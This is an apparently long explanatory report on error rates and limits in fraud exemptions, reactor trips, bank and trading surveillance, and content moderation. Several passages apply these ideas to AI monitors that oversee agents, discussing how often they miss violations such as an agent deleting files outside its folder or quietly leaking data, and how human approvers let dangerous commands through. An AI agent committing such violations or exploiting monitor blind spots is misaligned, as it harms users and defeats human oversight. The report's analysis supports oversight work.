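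The calculation includes payments that went through strong authentication, so the ceiling applies to all of the firm's business in that type of payment. Suppose the firm exempts a fifth of its payments by value, and the fraud rate is 0.2% among those and 0.02% among the rest. The overall rate is 0.056%, which is under the €250 ceiling, even though the rate among exempted payments is more than three times the ceiling. The firm must record the separate rates and give them to regulators on request, but the ceiling applies only to the overall rate.

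A firm that exceeds a ceiling must report this to its regulator immediately and explain how it will bring the rate down. If the rate stays too high for two consecutive quarters, the firm must stop using the exemption in the affected range. For example, a card fraud rate of 0.07% for two quarters would end the exemption for payments between €100 and €250, but the firm could still use it for smaller ones. The firm can resume after one quarter at or below the ceiling, once it has notified the regulator and provided evidence. The regulator doesn't have to prove negligence at any stage. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that only the firm applying the exemption needs a rate below the ceiling, so a customer's bank does not lose the exemption because a merchant's payment firm has a fraud problem.

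The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would keep an exemption based on risk analysis but might change its numerical limits. The final compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), leaves the conditions for a low-risk payment and the method of calculating fraud rates to new technical standards, which the EBA would have to submit in draft within a year of the regulation's entry into force. According to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026), the Council adopted its position on October 29, 2026, by 27 votes to none. In early November the European Parliament still had to vote on the regulation, so the existing ceilings still applied.

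The new text also makes a payment firm liable if it fails to monitor a payment and the payer loses money, and it puts the burden of proof on the firm. A firm with a poor detector could satisfy this rule by monitoring every payment but still exceed the fraud ceiling, which depends on how well all its defenses worked.

Regulators can also remove a numerical limit. The 2018 regulation exempts a contactless card payment in a shop only if it is €50 or less, with a further limit on the total value or number of consecutive payments. The British version, in the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook (FCA, 2026), now exempts any contactless payment that the firm identifies as low risk. This gives firms more freedom, but an outsider can no longer check compliance by looking at the amount.

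### The missing limit on false alarms

Neither regime sets a numerical limit on false alarms. For a reactor trip, a false alarm is a spurious shutdown. The process-industry standard requires the operator to set its own "maximum allowable spurious trip rate".

A limit on misses alone can make a design with more false alarms look attractive. Suppose a pressure sensor fails to detect 2% of dangerous conditions, and the trip in the example must miss no more than 0.2%. Two designs meet this limit if the sensors fail independently. The first uses two sensors and shuts down if either raises an alarm. It misses 0.04% of dangerous conditions but has about twice as many spurious shutdowns as a single sensor. The second uses three sensors and shuts down only if at least two agree. It misses about 0.12% and prevents most spurious shutdowns, but it requires buying a third sensor.

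A fraud ceiling creates the same temptation. Suppose the payment firm's fraud rises to €70,000 on €100 million of card payments, a rate of 0.07%. The firm then declines the riskiest €2 million, which includes €20,000 of fraud. The rate falls to 0.051%, which puts the firm back under the €250 ceiling, although 99% of the declined money was legitimate. The regulation's list of data that firms must monitor omits wrongly declined payments.

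The payment rules don't limit how many legitimate payments a firm may decline, but they restrain false alarms in other ways. A firm that suspects a payment can usually ask for authentication instead of declining it, a fallback the European Commission intended when it wrote the exemption. A false alarm then delays many customers by a few seconds. The exemption rewards low fraud by letting the firm spare its customers this delay. The new text would also require the EBA to balance fraud risk against the consumer experience, particularly for small payments.

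Leaving false alarms to the operator makes more sense for the reactor than for the payment firm, because the plant's owner loses production at every spurious shutdown and so has a good reason to prevent them. When a payment firm wrongly declines a payment, much of the harm falls on the customer. At the plant, though, false alarms can still become a safety problem if staff get tired of them and bypass the automatic shutdown. The process-industry standard therefore requires the operator to specify how staff will clear any bypass.

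### When a number is workable

A numerical limit works only if different people would count the outcomes in the same way. A burst reactor is easy to recognize, and a cardholder usually knows whether they made a payment. In content moderation, reviewers often disagree, so a platform could meet a 1% limit under one reviewer and exceed it under another. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose error rates for automated moderation but sets no maximum. For AI monitors, numerical limits work better when the rule being enforced is concrete. Anyone can check whether an agent deleted a file outside its project folder, but people would find it much harder to agree on whether the agent did more than the user wanted.

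Setting a limit on the miss rate also requires knowing the demand rate. At Kirkby, the engineers sorted more than 500 possible reactions into 13 groups and counted how often the plant ran each type. AI agents are less predictable. Replacing the best model in Gray Swan's tests with the worst would multiply the demands on the monitor by almost 80, so the miss rate would have to fall by the same factor, or nearly two SILs, to keep the harm constant.

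The fraud ceiling avoids this problem because it limits missed fraud as a share of all payments, which is roughly the base rate multiplied by the miss rate. If criminals attempt fraud more often, the firm has to catch a larger share of the attempts or lose the exemption. A regulator who does not know how often AI agents attempt violations could likewise limit completed violations per million actions. The operator could then comply by improving the monitor or choosing an agent that attempts fewer violations.

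But such a limit works only if the failures come to light. Nobody complains about successful money laundering the way fraud victims complain about fraud. The US standard for bank monitoring refers to "significant or systemic" failures instead of a percentage. A user will probably notice if an AI agent deletes a folder but may never learn that it leaked data. If the regulator counted only the violations operators reported, the operator that looked least carefully would have the best record. Planting test violations would help, as proof tests do for a trip. However, such tests cover only the kinds of violation the tester thought of, whereas a test of a shutdown valve closely resembles a real demand.

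Current monitors also fall short of the reliability that safety engineers expect in industry. The supervisor in the introductory example misses 10% of violations, which puts it just short of SIL 1. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) suggests the same figure, 0.1, for the chance that a human operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly. That may be optimistic for people who approve an agent's commands, since Anthropic's testers let through about 83% of the dangerous ones even early in a session.

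A busy monitor is also more like a high-demand system than a reactor trip. If agents take 100,000 actions a day and one in 10,000 is a violation, a monitor with a 10% miss rate lets through about one violation a day. The weakest high-demand system that meets SIL 1 may fail dangerously about once in 11 years. Most violations are far less serious than a burst reactor, so holding a monitor to that standard would be excessive except for the few actions that could cause comparable harm.

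Even for those actions, an AI monitor may be unable to qualify for a SIL, because its misses are largely systematic. The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 sorts AI software into three classes, broadly by how well existing safety methods can establish that it is reliable. The draft covers the first class, but covers the second only with additional requirements from a separate specification. For the third, which probably includes monitors built on large language models, a SIL applies only to the hardware that runs the software. The IEC lists the clarification about AI among the main changes in the final text, on which voting closed on November 13, 2026.

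A limit on an AI monitor's false alarms would be easier to enforce than a limit on its misses. The log records every command the monitor blocks, so an auditor can draw a sample and judge how many were harmless. To find the misses, the auditor would have to search the far larger number of commands the monitor let through.

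## Error in bank and market surveillance

Bank monitoring software compares transactions with rules or scores them with a statistical model. One common rule flags several cash deposits just under $10,000, because US banks must report deposits above that amount. A match produces an alert. An analyst compares the alert with the customer's history, then either closes it or opens a case. An investigator examines the case in more depth and decides whether to file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury.

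FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), which concerns Bank of America, sets out the broad legal test for filing. A bank must report transactions totaling at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they involve illegal funds, are meant to evade reporting rules, or have no apparent lawful purpose. It generally has 30 days to file after detecting the facts. Because the test is suspicion, neither filing a report nor closing an alert establishes whether a crime occurred. When a bank calls an alert false, it usually means only that its staff decided not to report it.

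Large banks often add a second automated step between the alert and the analyst. According to an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Bank of America uses a program called Event Processor, which combines alerts from monitoring software and referrals from employees into groups and gives each group a risk score. Only groups with high enough scores go on to investigation. Such a bank must therefore set two thresholds, one for raising an alert and one for acting on it.

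### What the 95% figure counts

People in the industry often say that 90% to 95% of alerts are false, usually without citing a source. The best primary source is a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks. In 2017 those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, which suggests that about 96% of alerts led to no report. That figure is approximate, since one report can cover several alerts and some reports begin with an employee's suspicion rather than an alert. The institute was also arguing for lighter rules, which gave it a reason to publicize wasted effort.

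The 96% is the share of alerts that are false, not the false-positive rate, which is the share of legitimate transactions that are flagged. If a bank's software flags 100,000 of 100 million transactions and 4,000 of those alerts deserve a report, 96% of the alerts are false but the false-positive rate is only about 0.1%. A vendor who offers to "cut the false-positive rate from 95% to 50%" is almost certainly talking about precision.

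The figure also doesn't show that the software is badly set. The 19 banks spent about $2.4 billion on all their anti-money-laundering and sanctions work, or at most $150 per alert and $3,750 per report. Generating 24 false alarms for each report might be acceptable if a typical report helped the police as much as a few days of a detective's time, but even a precision of 50% would be wasteful if most reports went unread.

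### Testing on both sides of the line

Banks adjust their thresholds by sampling. Suppose a rule flags any customer who receives more than $50,000 in wire transfers in a week. For an above-the-line test, the bank reviews the alerts for customers who received between $50,000 and $60,000. If hardly any of those alerts led to a report, the bank can consider raising the threshold to $60,000. For a below-the-line test, analysts investigate a sample of customers who received between $40,000 and $50,000, as if the software had flagged them. If some of these customers deserve a report, the bank has found misses and should consider lowering the threshold, then test the next band down.

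The method finds only misses that nearly triggered a rule. A launderer who moves $5,000 a week through each of 20 accounts is far below the line in this example, and no sample from the band between $40,000 and $50,000 will include them. Banks can sample more widely, but reportable cases are much rarer in a wider sample, so each one takes more work to find.

A bank also has to act on the results. In June 2026 the SEC fined Merrill Lynch, Bank of America's brokerage arm, for failing to file hundreds of reports (InvestmentNews, *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine*, 2026). Merrill relied on Event Processor and investigated only groups that scored 20 or more, although its own analyses had shown since at least April 2020 that some groups below 20 would have led to reports. The firms lowered the threshold in December 2023, reviewed the groups they had skipped, and filed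 numerous reports. Merrill neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, had already criticized the parent bank in December 2024 for a "systemic failure" to set appropriate thresholds for turning alerts into cases, and for having too few resources to investigate them. One badly chosen setting in shared software may therefore have caused misses at two firms. The bank may also have set its threshold by how many cases its staff could handle, which would be consistent with both faults, although the OCC's finding does not establish that.

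If Merrill failed to file 500 reports, its fine puts the cost of a miss at roughly $15,000. A firm should investigate a group when the chance of it leading to a report is at least the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss. At $150 per review, that threshold is 1%. If the firm expected regulators to discover only one miss in ten, the threshold would rise to 10%.

Fining firms over their own test results gives them only a limited incentive to avoid testing. A bank that never samples activity below its alert threshold has no record of ignoring what it found, but the OCC also faults banks for failing to tune their systems. A firm that tests and promptly lowers its threshold is in a better position than one that doesn't test or one that ignores its results, though no US rule specifies how many reportable cases it may knowingly leave below the threshold.

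### Why banks rarely learn who was guilty

FinCEN stores the reports in a database that investigators search, often long after a bank files. An investigator who finds a useful report has no general duty to tell the bank, and may have good reason not to while the inquiry is secret. In the Bank Policy Institute survey, banks that tracked follow-up from law enforcement said that a median of 4% of their reports led to any. That figure understates how many reports were useful, because a bank never sees most searches. In 2017 Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that European authorities investigated about 10% of reports further.

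Without knowing outcomes, a bank has to tune its software to its own analysts' decisions. If analysts consistently overlook one kind of laundering, above- and below-the-line tests will miss it too, and so will a model trained on their decisions. Measured precision can also rise without the software catching any more laundering. An analyst who is afraid of a fine may report a doubtful case instead of closing it, and a false alarm is then counted as a success.

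Akiva reports in *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties* that Treasury investigators found Bank of America relied heavily on police inquiries and warnings from other financial institutions to find suspicious activity, instead of using its own systems. The bank replied that it had invested billions in compliance and was "far along" in fixing the problems. Tips from outsiders can also partly show a bank what its software misses. If outsiders name 100 suspicious customers and the software had already flagged 30 of them, the software missed 70% of that group. The group isn't a random sample of launderers, but the bank's own analysts didn't choose it.

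### Who pays for each error

The bank pays for the analyst's time on a false alarm, but the customer may be harmed much more. A customer who triggers repeated alerts is expensive to keep, and closing the account ends both the expense and the risk of a fine. The customer then has little chance to correct a mistake, because US law forbids the bank to reveal that it filed a report. The law also protects the bank from lawsuits over the report itself, so reporting a doubtful case is usually safer for the bank than dismissing it.

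Closing accounts has become riskier for banks. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) describes reports that federal prosecutors have subpoenaed banks for the names of people whose accounts they allegedly closed and their reasons for closing them. The inquiry concerns possible "debanking", not the accuracy of monitoring software, but it gives banks a reason to weigh the harm from a wrongful closure.

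Most of the harm from a miss falls on the victims of the crime that produced the money. The bank pays only if a regulator finds the failure, though the penalty may then be large. *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions* (2026), a government announcement, says that Bank of America missed the deadline for reporting suspicious transactions worth over $5 billion. FinCEN's $1.2 billion penalty, which also covered other failures, was a little under 24 cents for each dollar reported late. The bank admitted willful violations, a term that in these civil cases includes reckless disregard.

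Penalties on this scale are rare and uneven. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities*, nearly all of it in a single penalty against TD Bank. A compliance manager cannot easily calculate a cost per missed case from such penalties. It is safer for the manager to avoid the failures that regulators punish most heavily, which tend to be long-running and known inside the bank, even if another change would catch more crime.

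### Payments the software never sees

TD Bank's failure came much more from leaving transactions unmonitored than from its choice of threshold. In October 2024 its US operations pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay about $3 billion in total. The Justice Department said TD's automated monitoring had excluded most checks and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that carries payroll and bill payments. Between January 2018 and April 2024, 92% of the bank's transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts. The OCC found "significant, long-standing, systemic breakdowns" in the monitoring program, a finding TD neither admitted nor denied.

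If suspicious payments had been spread evenly across TD's business, its software would have missed at least 92% of them at any threshold. Lowering the threshold would only have produced more alerts about the 8% of payments the software received. Above- and below-the-line tests would not have revealed the gap, since a payment that never enters the system has no score. The share of alerts that led to reports could also have looked normal. To find this kind of error, someone has to compare a list of everything the bank does with a list of what the software receives.

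A whole country can have similar gaps. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, evaluated the United States after a visit in March (FATF, 2026). According to Pycraft (2026), in *FATF US evaluation 2026*, the evaluators found a high or substantial level of effectiveness on nine of 11 outcomes, and listed financial intelligence and the supervision of core financial firms among the strengths. They gave the lowest grade to information about who really owns companies and to the supervision of businesses outside finance, two areas mostly outside banks' control. Among those businesses, lawyers, accountants and real estate agents have no comprehensive duties to prevent laundering.

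Both gaps make laundering harder for a bank's software to recognize. A payment from one company to another looks like ordinary trade if the bank cannot tell that the same person owns both. The US originally planned for about 32 million companies to report their owners to FinCEN, but after it narrowed the rule, the evaluators expected only about 11,667 foreign companies a year to report. They accepted that authorities can identify owners in complex investigations, but found that fragmented information hampers a more systematic search. The grades are expert judgments rather than measured miss rates, so they cannot show how much more laundering banks would catch with better ownership records.

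### Software that closes alerts

With so many false alarms, banks have a reason to let software close some alerts, but it can close the wrong ones. The OCC found that Community Federal Savings Bank in New York used an automated triage system that closed alerts needing further review because its logic, data and methods were faulty. The OCC also found that the bank had not adequately tuned its alert thresholds to the risks of its payment business, which had grown quickly since 2020 and included more cross-border activity. Willkie's *OCC orders NY-based bank to improve AML compliance controls* (2026) reports that the bank neither admitted nor denied the findings, and that the OCC acknowledged the bank had started to make corrections.

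According to the OCC's order, announced in May 2026, the system "auto-closed a very high percentage of all ingested alerts". Closing a high percentage can be reasonable, since about 96% of alerts at large banks led to no report, but it matters which alerts the system closes. Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts, 400 of which deserve a report, and software closes 9,000 of them, including 100 of the 400. Analysts then review 1,000 alerts and report 300. The share of reviewed alerts that lead to reports has risen from 4% to 30%, and the workload has fallen by 90%, but the bank now misses a quarter of the cases it would otherwise have reported. The bank could discover this only by sampling the closed alerts, about one in 90 of which would deserve a report.

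Central banks have published more encouraging evidence about detection. In Project Hertha (2025), the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements tested whether AI could find criminal networks by analyzing payments across many banks, since a single bank sees only its own part of a network. With this analysis, participants found 12% more illicit accounts than without it, and 26% more when the criminal behavior was new to them. However, the researchers simulated the 308 million transactions, so they knew which accounts were illicit. Real banks don't know this, and a model that finds simulated criminals may do worse against people who are trying to avoid it.

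US policy now favors wider use of such tools. The Treasury made promoting innovative technology for compliance one of its principles in March 2026, according to Willkie (2026). A bank could reasonably begin by using a model to rank alerts by urgency while analysts still review all of them. An error would then delay a report instead of preventing it, and the bank could use the analysts' decisions to measure the model's accuracy before letting it close any alerts.

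### Stopping a trading program

A broker's pre-trade controls have to act without waiting for an analyst, unlike bank monitoring. In 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which requires such controls for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them. The controls must check price, size and credit against preset limits and reject orders that appear to duplicate earlier ones. The broker must control them directly, review them regularly, and have its chief executive certify them every year. The rule lets the broker choose the limits and sets no permitted error rate.

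Knight Capital, a broker that handled a large share of US stock trading, had a limit but no automatic stop to enforce it. According to the SEC's 2013 order, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of Knight's eight order-routing servers. When the market opened on August 1, 2012, old code on that server began sending orders repeatedly, without registering that it had already filled them. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, and investors had to rescue it within days.

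Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alarms and nobody acted on them. No automated control enforced the $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares. By the end, the account held about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and owed about $3.15 billion in shares it had sold, together more than 3,000 times the limit. The firm's risk display depended on people watching it. When staff tried to fix the fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse.

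A stop set far above normal trading levels would have prevented most of the damage. If the positions and losses grew at a steady rate, a stop at $200 million, or 100 times the account's limit, would have triggered in under two minutes and held the loss to about $14 million. Such a stop would rarely interrupt legitimate trading, and Knight could have afforded the interruptions. If each false stop had cost $100,000 in lost business, the loss on August 1 would have covered 4,600 of them, or nearly two every trading day for ten years. Bank monitoring has no such easy threshold, because a launderer's payments can look much like anyone else's.

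The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule, far less than the firm had already lost. A broker has a strong financial reason to stop its own malfunctioning programs, whereas a bank that lets laundered money through may earn fees on it. Knight's case shows that the broker's incentive isn't always enough, particularly when a firm has never experienced the failure that the control would prevent.

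Limits on individual orders do little against market manipulation, which often appears only in a pattern of many orders. A trader might place large orders to move a price and cancel them before they are filled. Firms therefore run surveillance software over completed trades and canceled orders. In March 2024 the OCC and the Federal Reserve fined JPMorgan Chase about $348 million for gaps in this surveillance. The OCC said the bank had failed to monitor billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 venues. Two months later, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, found that the unmonitored orders on one exchange came largely from three algorithmic trading firms that used JPMorgan's access.

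As at TD Bank, much of the activity never reached the software meant to check it. This kind of miss is easier to find in trading than most others, because the exchange keeps its own record of every order. A firm can compare the number of orders in that record with the number its surveillance system received, without judging whether any of them was manipulative.

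## Error in automated content moderation

A platform records everything that passes through it, so it can check that every upload reached its screening software. It is much harder to check whether the software judged those uploads correctly, because a post can break the rules without anyone reporting it, and a user can lose a harmless post without appealing.

### From upload to appeal

Platforms often start screening by matching each upload's digital fingerprint against those of known files, such as copyrighted songs or images that investigators have already identified as child sexual abuse. YouTube's copyright matching system is called Content ID. According to Google's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, automated detection produced over 99% of Content ID claims in the second half of 2023. Matching software seldom confuses two files, but it misses everything that is not yet on its list.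 A correct match can still lead to a wrongful claim, for instance when a critic lawfully quotes ten seconds of a song.

Classifiers handle new material. A platform might remove a post automatically if the classifier gives it at least a 95% chance of breaking a rule, show it to fewer people if the chance is between 70% and 95%, and otherwise leave it alone. Reduced reach is a milder penalty than removal, but the author may not notice it and so is less likely to appeal an error.

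Social Media Today, a trade publication, reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

EU law requires human involvement only at the appeal stage. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users at least six months to complain about a decision. The platform must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means." That wording seems to let software do much of the work if staff oversee it. A user who loses can go to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, accepts disputes about posts left up as well as posts removed (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

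### What disputes reveal

Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes. This overturned about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the total. The other 99.65% were not necessarily correct, because uploaders may not dispute every wrong claim.

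Suppose a system makes 100,000 claims, uploaders dispute 500 and win 340, and uploaders always win when a disputed claim was wrong. Estimating the total number of wrongful claims from those 340 wins then requires knowing what share of the people wrongly affected filed a dispute.

| | 85% of wronged uploaders dispute | 2% of wronged uploaders dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Disputes | 500 | 500 |
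| Disputes won | 340 | 340 |
| Wrongful claims | 400 | 17,000 |
| Share of claims that are wrong | 0.4% | 17% |

Both columns would produce the same published statistics. Many wronged uploaders probably don't dispute the claims against them. As Techdirt's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report Shows The Absurd Volume Of Copyright Claims* (2021) points out, some may not know that they can. Others have little to gain, because rightsholders chose to collect advertising revenue instead of blocking the video on more than 90% of Content ID claims in 2025, and an uploader whose video earns a few cents has little reason to spend an evening on a dispute.

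A successful dispute doesn't prove a matching error. Google's *Transparency Report* says that uploaders win when the claimant releases the claim or doesn't respond in time. Some of those claimants may have had a valid claim that wasn't worth pursuing.

Despite these problems, reversals can still show that a platform's error rate is too high. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by employees of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, treats reversals as a minimum count of errors. In its example, a platform that has promised an error rate of no more than 3% makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 on appeal. If every reversal corrected a real mistake, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, and the platform has broken its promise however few people appealed. The conclusion would fail only if more than 36% of the reversals were made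 for other reasons, such as generosity or new evidence from the user.

The same method gives a minimum for missed violations. If the platform removes 140,000 posts only after users report them, and it correctly removed at most a million others, it caught no more than about 88% of violations on its own. In both cases, a low count doesn't show that the error rate is low. A falling count of reversals may even be a bad sign, because a platform can reduce reversals by rejecting more appeals.

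The counts must also cover the same decisions. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Reinstatements were 4.8% of removals. For the EU, TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were correct, which implies an error rate of 2.4%. The two figures differ in region, period and type of removal, so they do not contradict each other. TikTok may also have removed some of the reinstated videos in an earlier quarter.

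The European Commission says that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally under the Digital Services Act, or about 50 million decisions. People are more likely to appeal a decision they think they can overturn, so this doesn't mean that 30% of all moderation decisions were wrong.

### Sampling removals and views

To estimate wrongful removals without relying on complaints, a platform can have people review a random sample of removed posts. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes this method. Two reviewers may label the same post, and a third decides if they disagree. Precision is the share of removals that the reviewers judge correct. Like bank analysts, the reviewers miss any mistake they share with the software.

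Measuring misses requires a different sample, drawn from the posts that remain up. Platforms usually sample views rather than posts, so widely seen posts count for more. The share of views that show violating content is called prevalence. Snap's *Transparency Report* calls it the "violative view rate" and puts it at 0.01% for the first half of 2024, or one view in 10,000.

Prevalence is a good measure of how much harmful material people see, but it doesn't measure the share of violations the software misses. Suppose users upload 1,000 violations in a day and the platform removes 900 before anyone sees them. The remaining 100 get ten views each, out of a million views in total, so prevalence is 0.1%. Prevalence would rise to 0.2% if uploads of violations doubled and the software still removed 90% of them, or if uploads stayed the same and the software missed twice as many.

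The number of removals is even harder to interpret. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* discusses a quarter in late 2024 when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled, to 66.6 million. Users might have posted more of this content, the software might have caught more of it, or the software might have begun to remove harmless pictures. A rise in appeals would suggest the last explanation.

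### The figures that EU law requires

Article 15 of the DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Since July 2025, a common template for reporting has included accuracy, precision and recall (the catch rate). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that eight large platforms reported for the second half of 2025.

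The final column below is calculated from those figures. If all three describe the same posts, they determine what share of those posts were violations.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
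| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its software missed almost half of the violations. Nearly all the content in the calculation was harmless, so the misses barely affected the total. YouTube's figures for user content are more extreme. A program that flagged nothing would also have been about 98.9% accurate on that content. YouTube's recall is so low that the company may be counting violations differently from other platforms.

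The implied shares of violating posts suggest that the platforms tested their software on very different material. About 96% of the posts in TikTok's calculation would have been violations, far more than in an ordinary stream of uploads. Snapchat's figures cannot all describe the same posts, because a system with its precision and recall would be at least 89% accurate. Snapchat may have averaged across categories or used a different definition of accuracy. These figures are not suitable for ranking the platforms.

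Agarwal and colleagues point out that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does not define accuracy, so a platform could report the share of its decisions that nobody overturned. By that method, Content ID would have been 99.65% accurate in 2025, whatever its true error rate. The DSA does require platforms to explain their method, so readers can at least notice the problem. Platforms are also supposed to report accuracy for each official EU language, since a classifier may work well in German and badly in Maltese. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages.

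### Meta's higher threshold

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would require "much higher confidence" before its filters removed a post. He called this "a trade-off" in remarks quoted by Truth on the Market (2025), a law and economics blog.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the company's reason for raising thresholds. In December 2024 it removed millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals, excluding large spam attacks, were mistakes. Meta also switched off some error-prone systems, required several layers of review for some removals, and began to rely more on user reports for less serious violations. Any change in its results could therefore have several causes.

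Wrongful removals fell quickly. Meta said it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. Precision seems to have improved less. The December 2024 estimate was 80% to 90%, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives worldwide averages of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026.

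Meta's mistakes could have fallen a lot while its precision rose only modestly if it also removed less content. If a platform used to remove 100 posts, 20 of them wrongly, and now removes 50, five of them wrongly, its mistakes have fallen by 75%, but its precision has risen only from 80% to 90%. Correct removals have also fallen, from 80 to 45. If the number of violations is unchanged, the platform has avoided 15 wrongful removals but missed 35 more violations, which is worthwhile only if a wrongful removal is more than twice as bad as a miss. Meta reported removing less content in a range of policy areas, but it has not published the figures needed to do this calculation for its own change.

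The remaining mistakes look large or small depending on whether they are compared with removals or with all posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts wrongful removals that quarter at about one in ten removals and less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, which together come to over 570,000 a day.

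Meta said prevalence stayed largely unchanged in most problem areas after the announcement. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly in the first quarter, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. The clearest increase was in violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
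| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection software |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share roughly tripled in 18 months, but the higher threshold is probably not the only cause. The change in how reviewers labeled the samples could account for much of the jump in 2025, and wars and attacks produce more violent footage. Meta did say that its work to reduce mistakes contributed to the first increase. Its mistake figures for early 2025 cover only the United States, but its prevalence figures cover the whole platform, so any American increase would appear smaller in them.

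Prevalence also depends on what the rules forbid. Meta relaxed its rules on hateful speech at the same time, so SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, argues that the stable figures probably don't reflect what is happening on the platforms. If a platform stops treating an insult as a violation, views of that insult no longer count toward prevalence, even though people still see it.

Later improvements suggest that Meta can sometimes reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Meta credits large language models with cutting the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by the second quarter of 2026, while precision stayed around 91%. But a single software bug can set such progress back. One briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in the last quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*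 (2026).

### Content and complaints made by machines

Detecting fake accounts is the part of content moderation closest to one automated system supervising another. Meta (2026) reports acting against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Over the same period, its estimate of the share of daily users who were fake rose from about 4% to 5%. The extra removals seem to reflect more attempts to create fake accounts, and Meta may also have missed more of them.

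Removing a bot does little harm, but if one in 1,000 of the accounts removed in that fourth quarter belonged to a real person, 1.1 million people were affected. A platform can set a low threshold for removal and still restore real users quickly if it uses a test that is easy for people but expensive for bots, such as confirming a phone number.

AI-generated uploads are harder to handle because using AI often breaks no rule. Platforms can label such videos and leave them up. TikTok (2025) reported that it automatically labeled about 5.5 million videos in the first half of 2025 and removed fewer than 25,000 AI-generated ones for breaking its rules. A mistaken label does less damage than a mistaken removal, though it could lead viewers to dismiss genuine footage as fake. YouTube blocks some videos when a person claims that AI has copied their likeness. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for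 AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the uploader receives no penalty strike, but the claimant cannot leave the video up and share the revenue, as copyright owners often do.

Automated systems now also file many of the complaints. Google Search processed more than five billion copyright removal requests in 2025, a volume driven by automated reporting, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. Many of the requests were for pages that Google had never indexed, so they were useless but did little harm.

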